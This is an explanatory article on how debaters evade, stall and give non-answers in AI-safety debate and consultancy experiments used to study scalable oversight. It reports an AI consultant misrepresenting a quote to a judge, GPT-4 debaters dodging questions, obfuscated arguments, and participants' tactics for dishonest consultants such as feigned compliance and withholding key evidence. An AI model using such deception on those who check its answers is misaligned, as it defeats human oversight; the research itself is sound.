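# Evasion, Stalling and Non-Answers by Debaters Under Questioning

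## What counts as an evasive answer in a debate?

Debate is a method for supervising experts who know more than their supervisor. Two experts argue for opposing answers to a question, and the supervisor, acting as judge, picks one. AI safety researchers study debate because people increasingly have to check AI systems' answers to questions that those people could not answer themselves, a problem the field calls scalable oversight. Someone who just rates such answers can only reward what sounds true, but in a debate a second expert has the knowledge and the motive to point out what is false.

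A judge who does not know the subject has to find out where the two experts' accounts conflict, and the obvious way is to ask them. The expert with the wrong answer may lose the debate by replying truthfully, but a false reply may be caught. The remaining option is an evasive answer, which avoids giving the information the judge asked for.

### The debate and consultancy protocols

The most direct evidence on evasion in this setting comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), an experiment at New York University. The researchers used only the questions about old science fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions. Each debate set the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the whole story, which averaged about 27,700 characters. Because the stories are fiction,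 general knowledge was little help. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial credence (the probability a judge assigns to an answer) was between 45% and 55%.

The judge first states an opening credence, and each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns until the judge stops. A debater has 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 may be certified quotes, passages that the software highlights as verbatim from the story. The judge can trust certified quotes but has only the debater's word for everything else, including quotations the debater has merely typed in.

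On each turn the judge can ask questions, demand evidence or explain how the argument looks so far. The judge must also give a new credence, which the debaters see. The judge decides when to stop, under a scoring rule that applies a small penalty for every extra round. The software releases the two debaters' speeches together, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which one is dishonest.

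The judge's right to interrupt was added later. In the original proposal for debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei published in 2018, the judge did not question the debaters between turns. Michael and colleagues tried that format in pilots and found that judges stayed confused about basic matters while debaters kept arguing over the same points. An opponent can also ask questions, but only during an ordinary speech, because there is no separate cross-examination. Under the rules for the AI debaters in the same experiment, a debater may ignore an objection, and the opponent may keep raising it.

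The researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, 1,500 characters a turn with 500 of certified quotes, so that a round holds as much text as a round of debate. Only the consultant has read the story, so the judge has to notice any omissions without help.

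Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. They produced 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. Another 87 debates and 76 consultancies used GPT-4 as the expert and a human as the judge. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies (p = 0.04).

That margin was barely statistically significant when the researchers allowed for differences between judges, with a p-value of 0.0487 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The debates and consultancies also differed in timing and participants, since the debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June, with a partly different set of people. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if an informed opponent makes it harder to hide things. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

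With GPT-4 as the expert, judges scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is not a detectable difference. But those figures are from 2023, and GPT-4 debated badly, often repeating quotations it had already used. In a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described two later studies in which judges became more accurate as the AI debaters got stronger. He also mentioned DeepMind work that found no such benefit on exam questions with no source text.

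### "Honest" is the name of a side

In these experiments, the honest debater is the one with the correct answer to defend, and the dishonest debater has a wrong one. These labels don't describe conduct, so an honest debater can evade a question or lie, and a dishonest one can give a true and complete reply.

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of error in the roughly two dozen human debates that judges got wrong. In 8% of them, or about two, the honest debater had said something false and got caught. At least one honest debater lied on purpose because they thought it was the better strategy.

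Transcripts of debates about a single story show that a debater's side can have little to do with whether it evades a question. The story is about a Russian spy named Pashkov, and the question is why he sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted them as scapegoats for his own plans. In the GPT-4 version, the judge asked both debaters what those plans were. The honest debater replied that the text does not explicitly define them and repeated a quotation it had used in every earlier turn. The dishonest debater said much the same. Yet the story does state the plan. In the human debate on the same question, the dishonest debater quoted the order sending Pashkov to Stockholm to switch places with an American colonel.

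In the human consultancy on this question, the judge asked a dishonest consultant what evidence someone might use for the other answer. The consultant said that two Cuban agents had been arrested and a cache of arms found. This was true and favoured the correct answer, but the consultant left out the passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended up 60% confident in the wrong answer.

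Whether a reply is evasive is a separate question from whether it comes from the dishonest side. How often evasive replies come from that side has to be measured.

### Eight replies to one question

Suppose two debaters disagree about why a freighter in a story crashes on a moon. The correct answer is that the captain launched with a fuel leak he knew about, and the wrong answer is that a stowaway sabotaged the engine. In the text, the captain asks to see the fuel readings on the afternoon before the launch, and the mechanic warns him about the leak at supper that night. The judge asks, "When did the captain learn of the leak, and who told him?"

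| Kind of reply | What the debater does | Invented reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | Gives all the information asked for | "The mechanic told him, at supper the night before the launch." |
| Hedged answer | Gives an answer with its real uncertainty or limits attached | "Most likely from the mechanic, at supper the night before. He asks for the fuel readings that afternoon, so he may have guessed sooner." |
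| Partial answer | Gives one part and leaves out the rest | "The mechanic told him." |
| Dodge | Answers a different question | "He had flown that route for twenty years and never lost a crewman." |
| Vague answer | Keeps to the question but says nothing definite enough to use | "He became aware of various technical issues during the preparations." |
| Non-answer | Gives none of the information: a refusal, a slogan, a repeated claim | "As I've already shown, the stowaway wrecked the engine." |
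| Stalling | Puts the answer off so that the judge's time or patience runs out first | "That scene needs its context. I'll quote it properly next round." |
| False denial | Says, falsely, that the fact or the evidence does not exist | "Nobody told him. He had no idea there was a leak until the engine failed." |

Real replies mix these. A debater can answer half of a question, dodge the other half and promise a quotation for next time, all within the 750-character limit. That limit allows perhaps 130 words, and judges often ask two or three things at once, so a debater who leaves one out may be hiding something or may have run out of room. The partial answer in the table looks innocent for this reason, but it leaves out the time, which decides whether the captain is to blame.

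Stalling is the hardest form of evasion to identify from a single reply. The quote limit sometimes forces a debater to spread a long passage over two rounds, and a debater who was stalling would use the same words. The judge can tell the two apart only in the next round, if the judge requests one.

A false denial is a lie, not an evasion, but it belongs in the table because debaters use it for the same purpose. It answers the judge's question in the form requested, but the answer is false. An evasion leaves the question unanswered and may contain no false statement.

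A false denial is easier to refute than a dodge because it makes a definite claim about the text, which an opponent who has read the story can disprove with one certified quote. Against a dodge, the opponent can only complain that the question is still open. Michael and colleagues never told their judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually turned hard against a debater they caught in an obvious one. A false denial is much safer in consultancy, where there is no opponent to produce the quote. In feedback sessions during the experiment, participants listed it as an option for the dishonest consultant, who could respond to a judge's request for evidence on the other side by saying that the text contains none.

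Hedging raises the opposite difficulty, because a judge can easily mistake a hedge for an evasion. The hedged reply and the vague reply in the table both stop short of a flat statement. They differ in whether the story itself is uncertain, which the judge cannot check without seeing the story. A good hedge is somewhat recognizable because it commits to a most likely answer and gives the reason for doubt, here the fuel readings. A certified quote for that detail would help. But a dishonest debater can copy the form by inventing a doubt that isn't in the text. An honest debater short of space may also write only "probably the night before", which looks weak beside an opponent's confident falsehood.

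### How researchers classify replies in political interviews

Researchers have studied evasion in political interviews for decades, and the best-known scheme comes from the psychologist Peter Bull. In *On identifying questions, replies, and non-replies in political interviews* (1994), he set out guidelines for telling replies, which provide the information requested, from non-replies. He argued that responses lie on a continuum. Many fall in between, with the politician implying an answer or answering only part of the question. Bull and a colleague had already sorted the ways of not replying into a typology, which has kept growing. He counted 36 techniques in *Piers Morgan interviews Donald Trump* and 43 in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders*.

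Most of the evasions in the table have a counterpart on Bull's list. Clayman's *Answers and Evasions* (2001) includes a classic dodge, in which a media adviser tells Bill Clinton's running mate to respond to a question on abortion by saying that he wants to talk about the new direction for the country. Jessica Bott reports in a student blog on equivocation that Bull added a category for vague answers after watching Theresa May, then the British prime minister. Asked whether Britain should have access to the single European market, May said she wanted the best possible deal for trade in goods and services.

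Bull also separates overt evasion, where the speaker openly declines to answer, from covert evasion, where the speaker hides or never acknowledges that they haven't answered. *Can't answer?*, by Bull and Strawson, covers 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions, in which May replied to 11% of the opposition leader's questions. Her evasion was mostly covert. According to the University of York's *Theresa May–the evasive prime minister*, 43% of her evasive responses ignored the question and 26% answered a version she had modified. She also tended to state or imply that she had already answered. A debate judge can check that claim by scrolling up. The other forms are easier to miss, especially when the judge has asked several things at once.

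A smaller scheme suits debate transcripts better. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *I Never Said That*, condensed the older typologies into nine labels under three classes, and had annotators apply them to 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from interviews with US presidents. A clear reply states the information in the form requested. A clear non-reply openly withholds it: the speaker declines, claims ignorance or asks for clarification. Between them lies the ambivalent reply, with five labels: implicit, general, partial, dodging and deflection. (Their "dodging" means ignoring the question altogether. The dodge in the table is closer to their "deflection", which starts on the topic and shifts to a different point.)

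Annotators disagreed more about hedged or vague answers than about clear ones. Thomas and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.65 and 0.71 for telling ambivalent replies from the other two classes. It was 0.58 for "general" against "explicit", which is roughly the line between a vague answer and a full one. The annotators were trained, had the full interview to consult, and worked without a time limit.

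The scheme is still in use. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a report on a contest for automatic classifiers, keeps all nine labels, and *PolERo* (2026) adapts them to Romanian. But the scheme has no separate category for an honest hedge. One contest entry, *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), instructs its language model to leave replies that open with "It depends on..." in the ambivalent class. That may be fair for a politician, but if a debater's story really does leave the point open, this rule would group the most accurate reply available with the evasions.

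Two further differences limit what debate can borrow from either scheme. Thomas and colleagues chose not to judge a speaker's intentions, and their labels record whether a reply gives the information, not whether the information is true. The false denial about the captain would therefore count as a clear reply. Pleading ignorance also works differently in a debate. A president may not know something, but a debater has the whole text, so "I don't know" becomes "the story doesn't say", which is a claim about the evidence. If the claim is true, the debater has answered the question, and if the debater knows it is false, it is a false denial.

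## How do dishonest debaters avoid a question?

The transcripts that Michael and colleagues published with their experiment are the best place to see how dishonest debaters avoid questions. The researchers chose some transcripts because they were interesting and drew the rest at random, five from each kind of session. All five of the random human consultancies have an honest consultant, so the published evidence on dishonest human consultants consists of two sessions that the researchers chose. The transcripts can't show how often debaters use a given tactic.

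In the error analysis, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, or about 13 sessions. This gives a rough idea of how much withheld evidence matters, but it doesn't distinguish between the ways consultants withheld it.

### A consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict

The fullest example is the consultancy on Fetler's story *The Cool War* (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, 1963). The consultant had to argue that Pashkov armed the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, when Pashkov really wanted scapegoats.

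The evidence for the correct answer is scattered across the story. During the sale, Pashkov slips one of the Cubans' invoices into his pocket, and he later drops it on the front seat of a stolen car. An officer then tells him that two Cuban agents are under arrest, that they left a stolen car with an ammunition invoice in it, and that they say a "fat little Russian" framed them. The wrong answer rests mostly on one remark Pashkov makes to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

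The session lasted eleven rounds, against an average of four for human consultancies. The judge started at 50%.

| Round | What the judge wanted | What the consultant supplied | Judge's credence in the wrong answer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An opening statement | A plot summary, with the "disturbance" remark typed in but not certified | 50% |
| 2 | More of the same | The scene at the Cubans' hotel room, with the remark now certified | 50% |
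| 3 | Certified quotes of the sale | The sale, much of it still only typed | 50% |
| 4 | Evidence that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans | The remark again, then a kidnapping plot | 50% |
| 5 | Evidence for the other answer | A talk with a surgeon, then part of the report of the Cubans' arrest | 70% |
| 6 | A more complete summary | Eight plot points, without the arrest or the stolen car | 50% |
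| 7 | The first 500 characters of the story | The opening scene | 50% |
| 8 | The last 500 characters | The closing scene | 46% |
| 9 | Evidence of Pashkov's intentions | A request to rephrase, then the hotel scene again | 50% |
| 10 | Intentions in Pashkov's own words or thoughts | The remark again | 50% |
| 11 | Confirmation that this was the real Pashkov | A long account of who was disguised as whom | 60% |

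After round 2, the judge warned the consultant that they were watching for any line the consultant seemed unwilling to quote. But a judge who hasn't read the story can only notice gaps that are visible without knowing it. In round 3, the consultant typed out the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice. This did the consultant no harm, because the judge couldn't know that the invoice would turn up again in a stolen car.

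After round 4, the judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to argue for the other answer, and asked for certified quotes. The consultant agreed at once. Their reply used roughly 320 of its 500 characters of certified quotes on Pashkov discussing his new face with a surgeon, which has nothing to do with the Cubans. It then quoted the report of the arrest. The certified part ended mid-sentence, so the consultant typed the rest of the sentence, correctly explained that they had run out of quote space, and offered to certify it next turn. But they never mentioned the claim that a Russian framed the Cubans, which comes less than forty words further on in the story.

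The consultant also said that the arrest was the only evidence they could think of for the other side, and that anyone defending that answer would do best to plant fake plot points from the start.

The judge's request was a sensible test, but it raised credence in the wrong answer from 50% to 70%, the biggest rise of the session. When someone seems willing to argue the other side but makes only a weak case, it looks as if no stronger case exists.

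The judge then asked for a fuller summary, which gave the consultant another chance to mention the stolen car, but the consultant left it out. The published transcripts give the position of every certified quote in the story. Comparing this session with the debate on the same question shows that one quote in the summary begins fewer than thirty words after the line in which Pashkov plants the invoice.

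The consultant fully complied with the requests for the first and last 500 characters, which carried no risk because neither scene mentions the Cubans. When the judge went back to asking about intentions, the consultant asked the judge to be more specific or rephrase, said they didn't want to waste the turn, and filled it with material the judge had already seen. One round later, the consultant repeated the "disturbance" remark, which by then had appeared in five of their ten speeches, and wondered how it could be any more explicit. The remark doesn't include Pashkov's reason for selling the arms, though the consultant kept paraphrasing it as if it did. The judge accepted the point and apologised.

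They stopped a round later at 60% for the wrong answer, and said that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

### The same question with an opponent in the room

In the human debate on this question, the opening speech for the wrong answer matches the consultant's opening almost word for word. The same person may have written both. The debate and the consultancy had different judges, because the researchers didn't let anyone judge the same story twice.

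This time the honest debater's first speech contained a certified quote of the Cubans' claim that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The judge still went to 70% for the wrong answer at first, because they had overlooked the words "small arms" in the honest debater's evidence, a mistake they later admitted. The judge asked the honest debater whether the "fat little Russian" was Pashkov and why an ambulance mattered, and the debater answered both questions, with a quote for each.

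The judge also asked the dishonest debater to quote a whole passage. The debater had quoted the "disturbance" remark and, from a little further on, the Cubans' talk of ammunition, but had left out the part in between, where Pashkov pockets the invoice.

The dishonest debater didn't quote the passage the judge had asked for in the next round. They said they were confused about why their opponent was citing an ambulance, and used their quotes on a later joke about sending Latin American dictators to Siberia. The judge moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked for the passage again, saying it was the only evidence from that debater that mattered. In round 3 the debater replied "Yes!", explained that the passage was too long for the quote limit, and gave about half of it.

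This was also true. The debater counted 429 characters in the passage, and the limit was 250. But the debater could have quoted all of it over two rounds by starting when the judge first asked. It's impossible to tell whether they were hiding the invoice or preferred the other quotes. The half they finally quoted included the invoice. In the same round, the honest debater quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the stolen car, and the judge ended the debate at 99% for the correct answer. The judge said this was because the honest debater's evidence all came later in the story and the opponent hadn't contested any of it.

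The difference between 60% wrong and 99% right is weak evidence for debate over consultancy, since the researchers chose this question because debate had worked on it and consultancy hadn't. But the two transcripts do show how an opponent can defeat this kind of evasion. The consultant could hide the framing for eleven rounds because nobody else in the session knew about it. The dishonest debater gained little by delaying, because the judge was getting the missing evidence from the other side.

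### How the individual tactics work

The bluntest tactic is to deny that the story contains evidence for the correct answer. In a randomly sampled debate about who owned an asteroid, the correct answer was that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater's opening speech claimed that nothing in the story suggested the asteroid's size mattered. The honest debater's opening, written at the same time, quoted the line stating the rule. The judge moved to 85% confidence in the correct answer and asked the dishonest debater to respond.

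The debater now said that the character who stated the rule was lying. The judge asked for evidence of the lie and of the wrong answer's claim that the character's grandfather had bought the asteroid. The debater gave a motive for lying and several certified quotes, none of which mentioned a purchase. The judge finished at 99%.

A true denial sounds much the same. In one of the random consultancies, the judge asked whether the story mentioned a farmer, and the honest consultant replied "No lol". The judge eventually voted correctly with 98% confidence, but complained that the consultant might have left out key evidence.

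Cutting a quote is subtler, because a certified quote doesn't show the judge the text around it. In the other selected consultancy with a dishonest human consultant, about a story called "Muck Man", the consultant at first quoted the text before and after a statement that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, but left out the statement itself. The gap can be as small as one word. A dishonest debater trying to prove that a character called McCray felt excited certified "McCray", "was" and "surprised" as three separate quotes, and their positions show that one word is missing between the last two. The judge ended the debate after that round, so nobody asked about the missing word.

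Debaters who say they have reached the quote limit usually also promise more quotes next turn, and they are often sincere. In the debate about McCray, both debaters ended their openings by promising more quotes. An honest consultant in another session ended two consecutive speeches with "more to come". Running out of space was suspicious in round 5 of the Pashkov consultancy because most of the quoted text was about a surgeon, although the judge had asked for evidence about the Cubans. The judge could have noticed this by looking back at the speech.

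Asking the judge to rephrase a question uses up a turn and shifts the blame to the judge. It works best when the question really was unclear. The Pashkov judge had complained of "an expressive lack", a phrase that may have genuinely confused the consultant. But the same message asked for evidence of Pashkov's intentions, which was clear enough to answer. The dishonest debater's confusion about the ambulance seems less innocent. The judge had asked whether the debater agreed with their opponent's account of the story, and the debater avoided saying yes or no by replying "I'm a little confused".

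Another way to put the judge on the defensive is to repeat an earlier quote. The judge wants to know what else the story contains, and the repetition implies that they failed to understand what they already had. The Pashkov judge apologised in response. Unlike GPT-4, human experts rarely repeated quotes. Repeats made up only 2% of the material quoted by human consultants and 3% of that quoted by human debaters.

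The hardest tactic to object to is a generous reply full of irrelevant material, because the debater is visibly making an effort. Language models can do this too. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes a session in which a human judge objected that an AI consultant, which was arguing for a wrong answer, had given no evidence of a senator's involvement in an incident. The consultant called the request valid, claimed to have a direct mention of a senator, and quoted a character saying that they would hear about it "through the usual channels". The quoted words mention no senator. When the judge pressed again, the consultant appealed to what the context implied. That system is now old, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which regards debate as a promising way to train models, still describes preventing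 the exploitation of judges as an unsolved challenge.

Some debaters blame the text for their lack of evidence. In a random debate about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", the dishonest debater had to show that scorpion-like aliens planned to rob the hero and hold him for ransom. The judge asked for evidence of the plan. The debater said there was no direct evidence because the story breaks off too early, and instead offered quotes about the alien queen's temper and her love of jewels. The debater then accused the opponent of lying about where some emeralds had been.

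The dishonest debater won because of the accusation in the speech, which gave the judge something else to ask about, and not because of the evasion. The judge's credence in the wrong answer fell from 65% to 50% after the evasive reply. It rose to 90% only in the next round, after the honest debater admitted the mistake about the emeralds. The judge then said that catching the honest debater in a second lie was enough to decide the vote.

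Some debaters barely try. In another random debate, the judge asked the dishonest debater for evidence about a royal family. The debater replied only by asking whether the judge had considered voting for them because it would make them happy. The judge, who also complained about the debater's emojis, raised their confidence in the correct answer from 75% to 99%.

### Advice for dishonest consultants

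Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions where participants reviewed debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. By then the participants already had plenty of practice at human debate, so they mostly discussed consultancy and AI debaters. The resulting notes include tips for both the honest and the dishonest side.

Besides the flat denial, a dishonest consultant can respond to the judge's request for evidence for the other answer by pretending to comply. The notes recommend this especially when the judge starts to wonder why anyone would have written an answer option that nothing in the story supports.

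Denial had a weakness in this experiment because judges knew that the wrong answer was there to tempt them, so they could expect the story to contain some evidence for both options. A consultant who said there was none at all for the other option was therefore making an odd claim. Conceding one weak piece of evidence met the judge's expectation and let the consultant keep back the strong pieces. The Pashkov consultant did this in round 5. It isn't clear whether that consultant was following the advice or whether the advice came from sessions like that one.

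Of the consultant's ten replies after the opening statement, six began with agreement, such as "Sure!" or "Totally". The notes tell everyone, including judges and honest debaters, to be as cooperative as possible and to address questions even when they seem unimportant. If everyone follows that advice, a friendly tone does little to show which side a debater is on. The notes also warn judges not to believe a debater merely for engaging with them, and say that asking for evidence for the other side might not work.

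The experiment ranked participants on leaderboards, so they had reason to look for tactics that won. But these are a small group's opinions about what worked. Nobody compared consultants who denied everything with consultants who pretended to comply.

### Vague and shifting answers in the 2020 physics debates

The tactics above mostly concern access to a text. Earlier experiments at OpenAI used simple but counterintuitive physics questions, with no story to quote from, and the evasions there had more to do with the meaning of words. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano listed the problems they had run into but gave no figures for how often each one occurred.

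In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid giving precise answers, steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument, or deliberately misread what the opponent had said. The researchers responded by imposing a structure in which each debater stated a set of claims and could object to the other's. One disputed claim then became the sole subject of the next round, so a debater couldn't escape a question by changing the subject. Whoever won the final round won the debate.

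A dishonest debater could change what their own words meant. Suppose they want to establish a false conclusion Y, so they assert X and argue that X implies Y. X has two readings. On the first reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on the second, it implies Y but is false. When the opponent attacks X, the debater says they meant the first reading. When the opponent attacks the step from X to Y, the debater switches to the second.

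The researchers' simplest illustration uses prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater claims there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent questions the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent questions the second. Each answer is correct on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice.

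In the physics debates, the ambiguous term was sometimes "the iceberg", in a question about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside. It could mean the ice and the air together or the ice alone, and these displace different amounts of water. A debater could defend one step using one meaning and the next step using the other.

If an ambiguous statement has only two readings, the opponent can ask which one the debater meant. This stops working when defining a concept precisely would take more text than the judge has time to read, because the debater will always have some ambiguity left to use. The judge also can't vote against everyone who is ambiguous, since honest debaters explaining something unfamiliar in limited space will be ambiguous too. The researchers responded by introducing a form of cross-examination that made it harder for debaters to adapt their definitions to later attacks.

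The structured format also created a new way to stall. If the debater who chose which claim to examine next was picked at random each time, the dishonest debater could keep choosing the same question, and the debate would never reach a point small enough for the judge to decide. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by deducting a little from a debater's score each time they chose.

Researchers had no fix for a problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few errors and neither debater knows where the errors are. The dishonest debater can then answer every question directly, and almost every answer will be correct. There may be no evasion for the judge to notice, and the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still says dishonest debaters can exploit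 this, and calls for more experiments with human judges.

Michael and colleagues looked for obfuscated arguments in their story debates and didn't find them to be a significant problem. One likely reason is that the damaging evidence in a story is usually a particular line that both debaters have read.

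## Why does stalling work on a judge?

A debater who wants to keep a damaging line of the story from the judge only has to stall until the judge stops asking. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges lost points for every extra round, but debaters could stall without losing any.

### The price of another round

The judge's score at the end of a session is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the credence the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, whichever answer is correct. Before any charge for rounds, a judge at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. The judging screen showed both outcomes for the judge's current credence.

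Under this rule, judges do best on average by stating what they believe. If a judge has credences Q but states P, the expected loss from doing so is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which is zero only when the two match. The penalty for rounds doesn't depend on the stated credence, so it gives judges no reason to misreport.

A judge who believes the chance is p therefore expects to score p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), minus the deductions. Before deductions, this score is the negative of the judge's uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so a judge at 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty and a judge at 90% has 0.47. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

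A judge who is at 50% needs to move to about 63% for either answer to offset the penalty for another round, while a judge at 90% only needs to move to 92%. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with the 90% case in mind, hoping that judges would continue until they were very confident or fairly sure that more rounds wouldn't help.

A judge who is 90% confident can't expect to become more confident on average, because if they did, they should be more confident already. If they will probably rise to 92%, they must also allow for a small chance of a large fall. Suppose the judge ends the next round at 92% in 30 cases out of 31 and at 30% in the other. The average is still 90%, and the round removes an average of 0.051 bits of uncertainty, just enough to justify holding it. So a confident judge asks for another round largely for the small chance of learning that they are wrong, and a dishonest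 debater who stalls is trying to remove that chance.

The rule also applies to each round separately. It can make sense to accept a poor round if it leads to a better one, for example when a long quotation takes two rounds to deliver. A staller who promises the evidence next round is asking the judge to accept a poor round for the same reason.

### What judges got for their money

Michael and colleagues measured how far each session moved the judge towards the correct answer by taking log₂ of the ratio of final to opening credence in that answer. They then averaged this per round.

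| Setting | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Average judge score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 2.7 | 0.09 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 0.01 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 0.00 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 0.01 | 169 | −1.16 |

The judge gained 0.09 bits from a round of human debate, against a penalty of 0.05 for the round. In human consultancy, the penalty for a round was five times the gain, even though consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined.

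The gain from consultancy was only 0.01 because sessions that misled the judge counted as negative gains, and these losses to dishonest consultants nearly cancelled out what judges learned from honest ones. The 2023 GPT-4 sessions had a different problem, which was that the model supplied very little new text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment with human judges and AI advisers, found that debate beat consultancy by 4–10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

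Judges of human consultancies scored worse on average than if they had said 50% and left immediately, even though they picked the right answer in 74% of sessions. This is partly due to the penalty for each round, which comes to 0.20 over four rounds. Without it, the average would still be about −1.04, compared with −1 for saying 50%, because a logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes harshly and these judges tended to be overconfident. A judge who said 90% every time and was right 74% of the time would score −0.98 before any penalty, hardly better than saying 50%. With the same accuracy, a judge who always said 74% would score −0.83, but four rounds would lower that to −1.03.

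So the judges did worse than a coin flip in score, but not in accuracy. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty, and a judge with more time to spare would set a lower one.

(The numbers don't quite add up. In the other three settings, starting from −1 and adding the net gain per round gives the reported score to within 0.01. For human consultancy it gives −1.16, not −1.24. One possible reason is that the long consultancies went worse than the short ones, which a per-round average would understate.)

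### How a staller gains either way

A debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, with no penalty for length. Michael and colleagues left out a length penalty because it might lead a debater who expected to lose to make a worse argument just to end the debate sooner. They expected the judge's limited patience to keep debaters efficient anyway. That should work on a debater with good evidence, but a debater with bad evidence wants the judge to run out of patience.

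Suppose a judge is at 50% and asks a question whose true answer would move them to 90% for the correct side. A dishonest debater who answers truthfully scores log₂(0.1), or −3.32. If the debater stalls and the judge gives up, the debater scores −1. If the judge asks for another round instead, the debater loses nothing and can stall again, while the judge loses 0.05 from their score.

After a wasted round, the judge also has reason to expect less from the next one, so giving up can be correct under the scoring rule. In the feedback sessions, participants advised judges of AI debaters to consider ending with low confidence if they weren't learning much. A judge who stops at 50% has at least not been misled. But stalling leaves the judge's credence where it was, and a judge who stops with 70% on the wrong answer scores −1.74 before charges.

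Continuing to ask questions is a gamble. The judge who questioned the consultant about Pashkov and the Cubans lost about half a point for the rounds used and still chose the wrong answer. In the consultancy about "Muck Man", the judge's credence in the wrong answer had risen from 45% to 65% after six rounds, which had taken about 0.30 off the score. Had the judge stopped there, the score would have been about −1.8. The consultant's seventh speech finally included the statement that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, and the judge went on to choose correctly. This judge had been asking for the gaps between earlier quotes, so they had some reason to think that more rounds would help. Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical for a consultancy.

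Stalling works less well when there is an opponent, because the judge's 0.05 also buys a speech from the other side.

The charge also doesn't account for the time between turns. Participants could log in and take their turns at any time, although the researchers set aside hours each week for near-live debates. In the human debate about Pashkov, the judge explained an oversight by saying they weren't sure where they had been mentally "last week". When turns are that far apart, a debater who promises to quote something next round is asking a lot of the judge.

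### Judges who stop too early

Judges sometimes gave up even when nobody was stalling. In 25% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict (about six), the judge voted after a single round. In another 8% (about two), the judge switched to the other answer and ended the debate immediately. The equivalent figures for consultancies were 8% and 4%. These figures cover only wrong verdicts, so it's hard to say how risky a quick vote is without knowing how many correct verdicts were just as quick.

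One of these debates was about the story "The Avenger", in which scientists create a superhuman named Robert to fight alien invaders. Robert kills a man named Peter, and the question is what the opening scene shows about Robert. The correct answer is that he is torn between logic and his emotions about the killing. The honest debater quoted Robert describing a tear trickling down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted him calling himself a being of logic who doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer and ended the debate before the honest debater could reply to the second quote.

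The judge was at 70%, and another round would have been worthwhile if it had moved them to about 74%. They admitted that they wouldn't normally vote after one round, but thought there was "likely to be no follow up", so they had decided in advance that a second round would be worthless. This judge reached that view unprompted, but a debater who stalls can try to persuade a judge of it.

Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped early because judging another round took time and effort, which the researchers hadn't counted when they set the scoring penalty for each round. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, and all they could gain from getting the answer right was a place on a leaderboard.

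The researchers suggest two remedies but tested neither. One is to reward accuracy more, which has the same effect as reducing the penalty for each round. Doubling the reward would lower the break-even point to 0.025 bits, but the average round of human consultancy would still fall short of that.

The other remedy is to make judges wait at least one extra round after the first round, and again after any change of mind. In debate this would probably help, because it would guarantee the honest debater a reply to the opponent's opening speech, which "The Avenger" debate lacked. If an extra round had corrected all eight or so of these mistakes, accuracy in human debate would have risen from 84% to about 89%. The real gain would have been smaller, because some judges who had voted correctly would have persuaded themselves to switch to the wrong answer during the extra round.

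A compulsory round can help a staller, because it guarantees a dishonest debater another speech in which to win back a judge who has just switched to the correct answer. That seems an acceptable drawback in debate, where an opponent can use the extra round too. In consultancy, only the consultant can use it, and a dishonest one can fill it with more plot summary. The rule also doesn't prevent a debater from stalling for longer than the compulsory round lasts.

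Fixing the total length of a debate would be worse than setting a minimum number of rounds. Michael and colleagues want debaters always to argue as if the opponent might get another turn to refute them. A minimum allows this, but if everyone knew which round was the last, a staller would know exactly how long to hold out.

### Slow replies as a sign of lying

A debater can also be slow within a round. The software hid this from judges, so they may have missed a useful clue.

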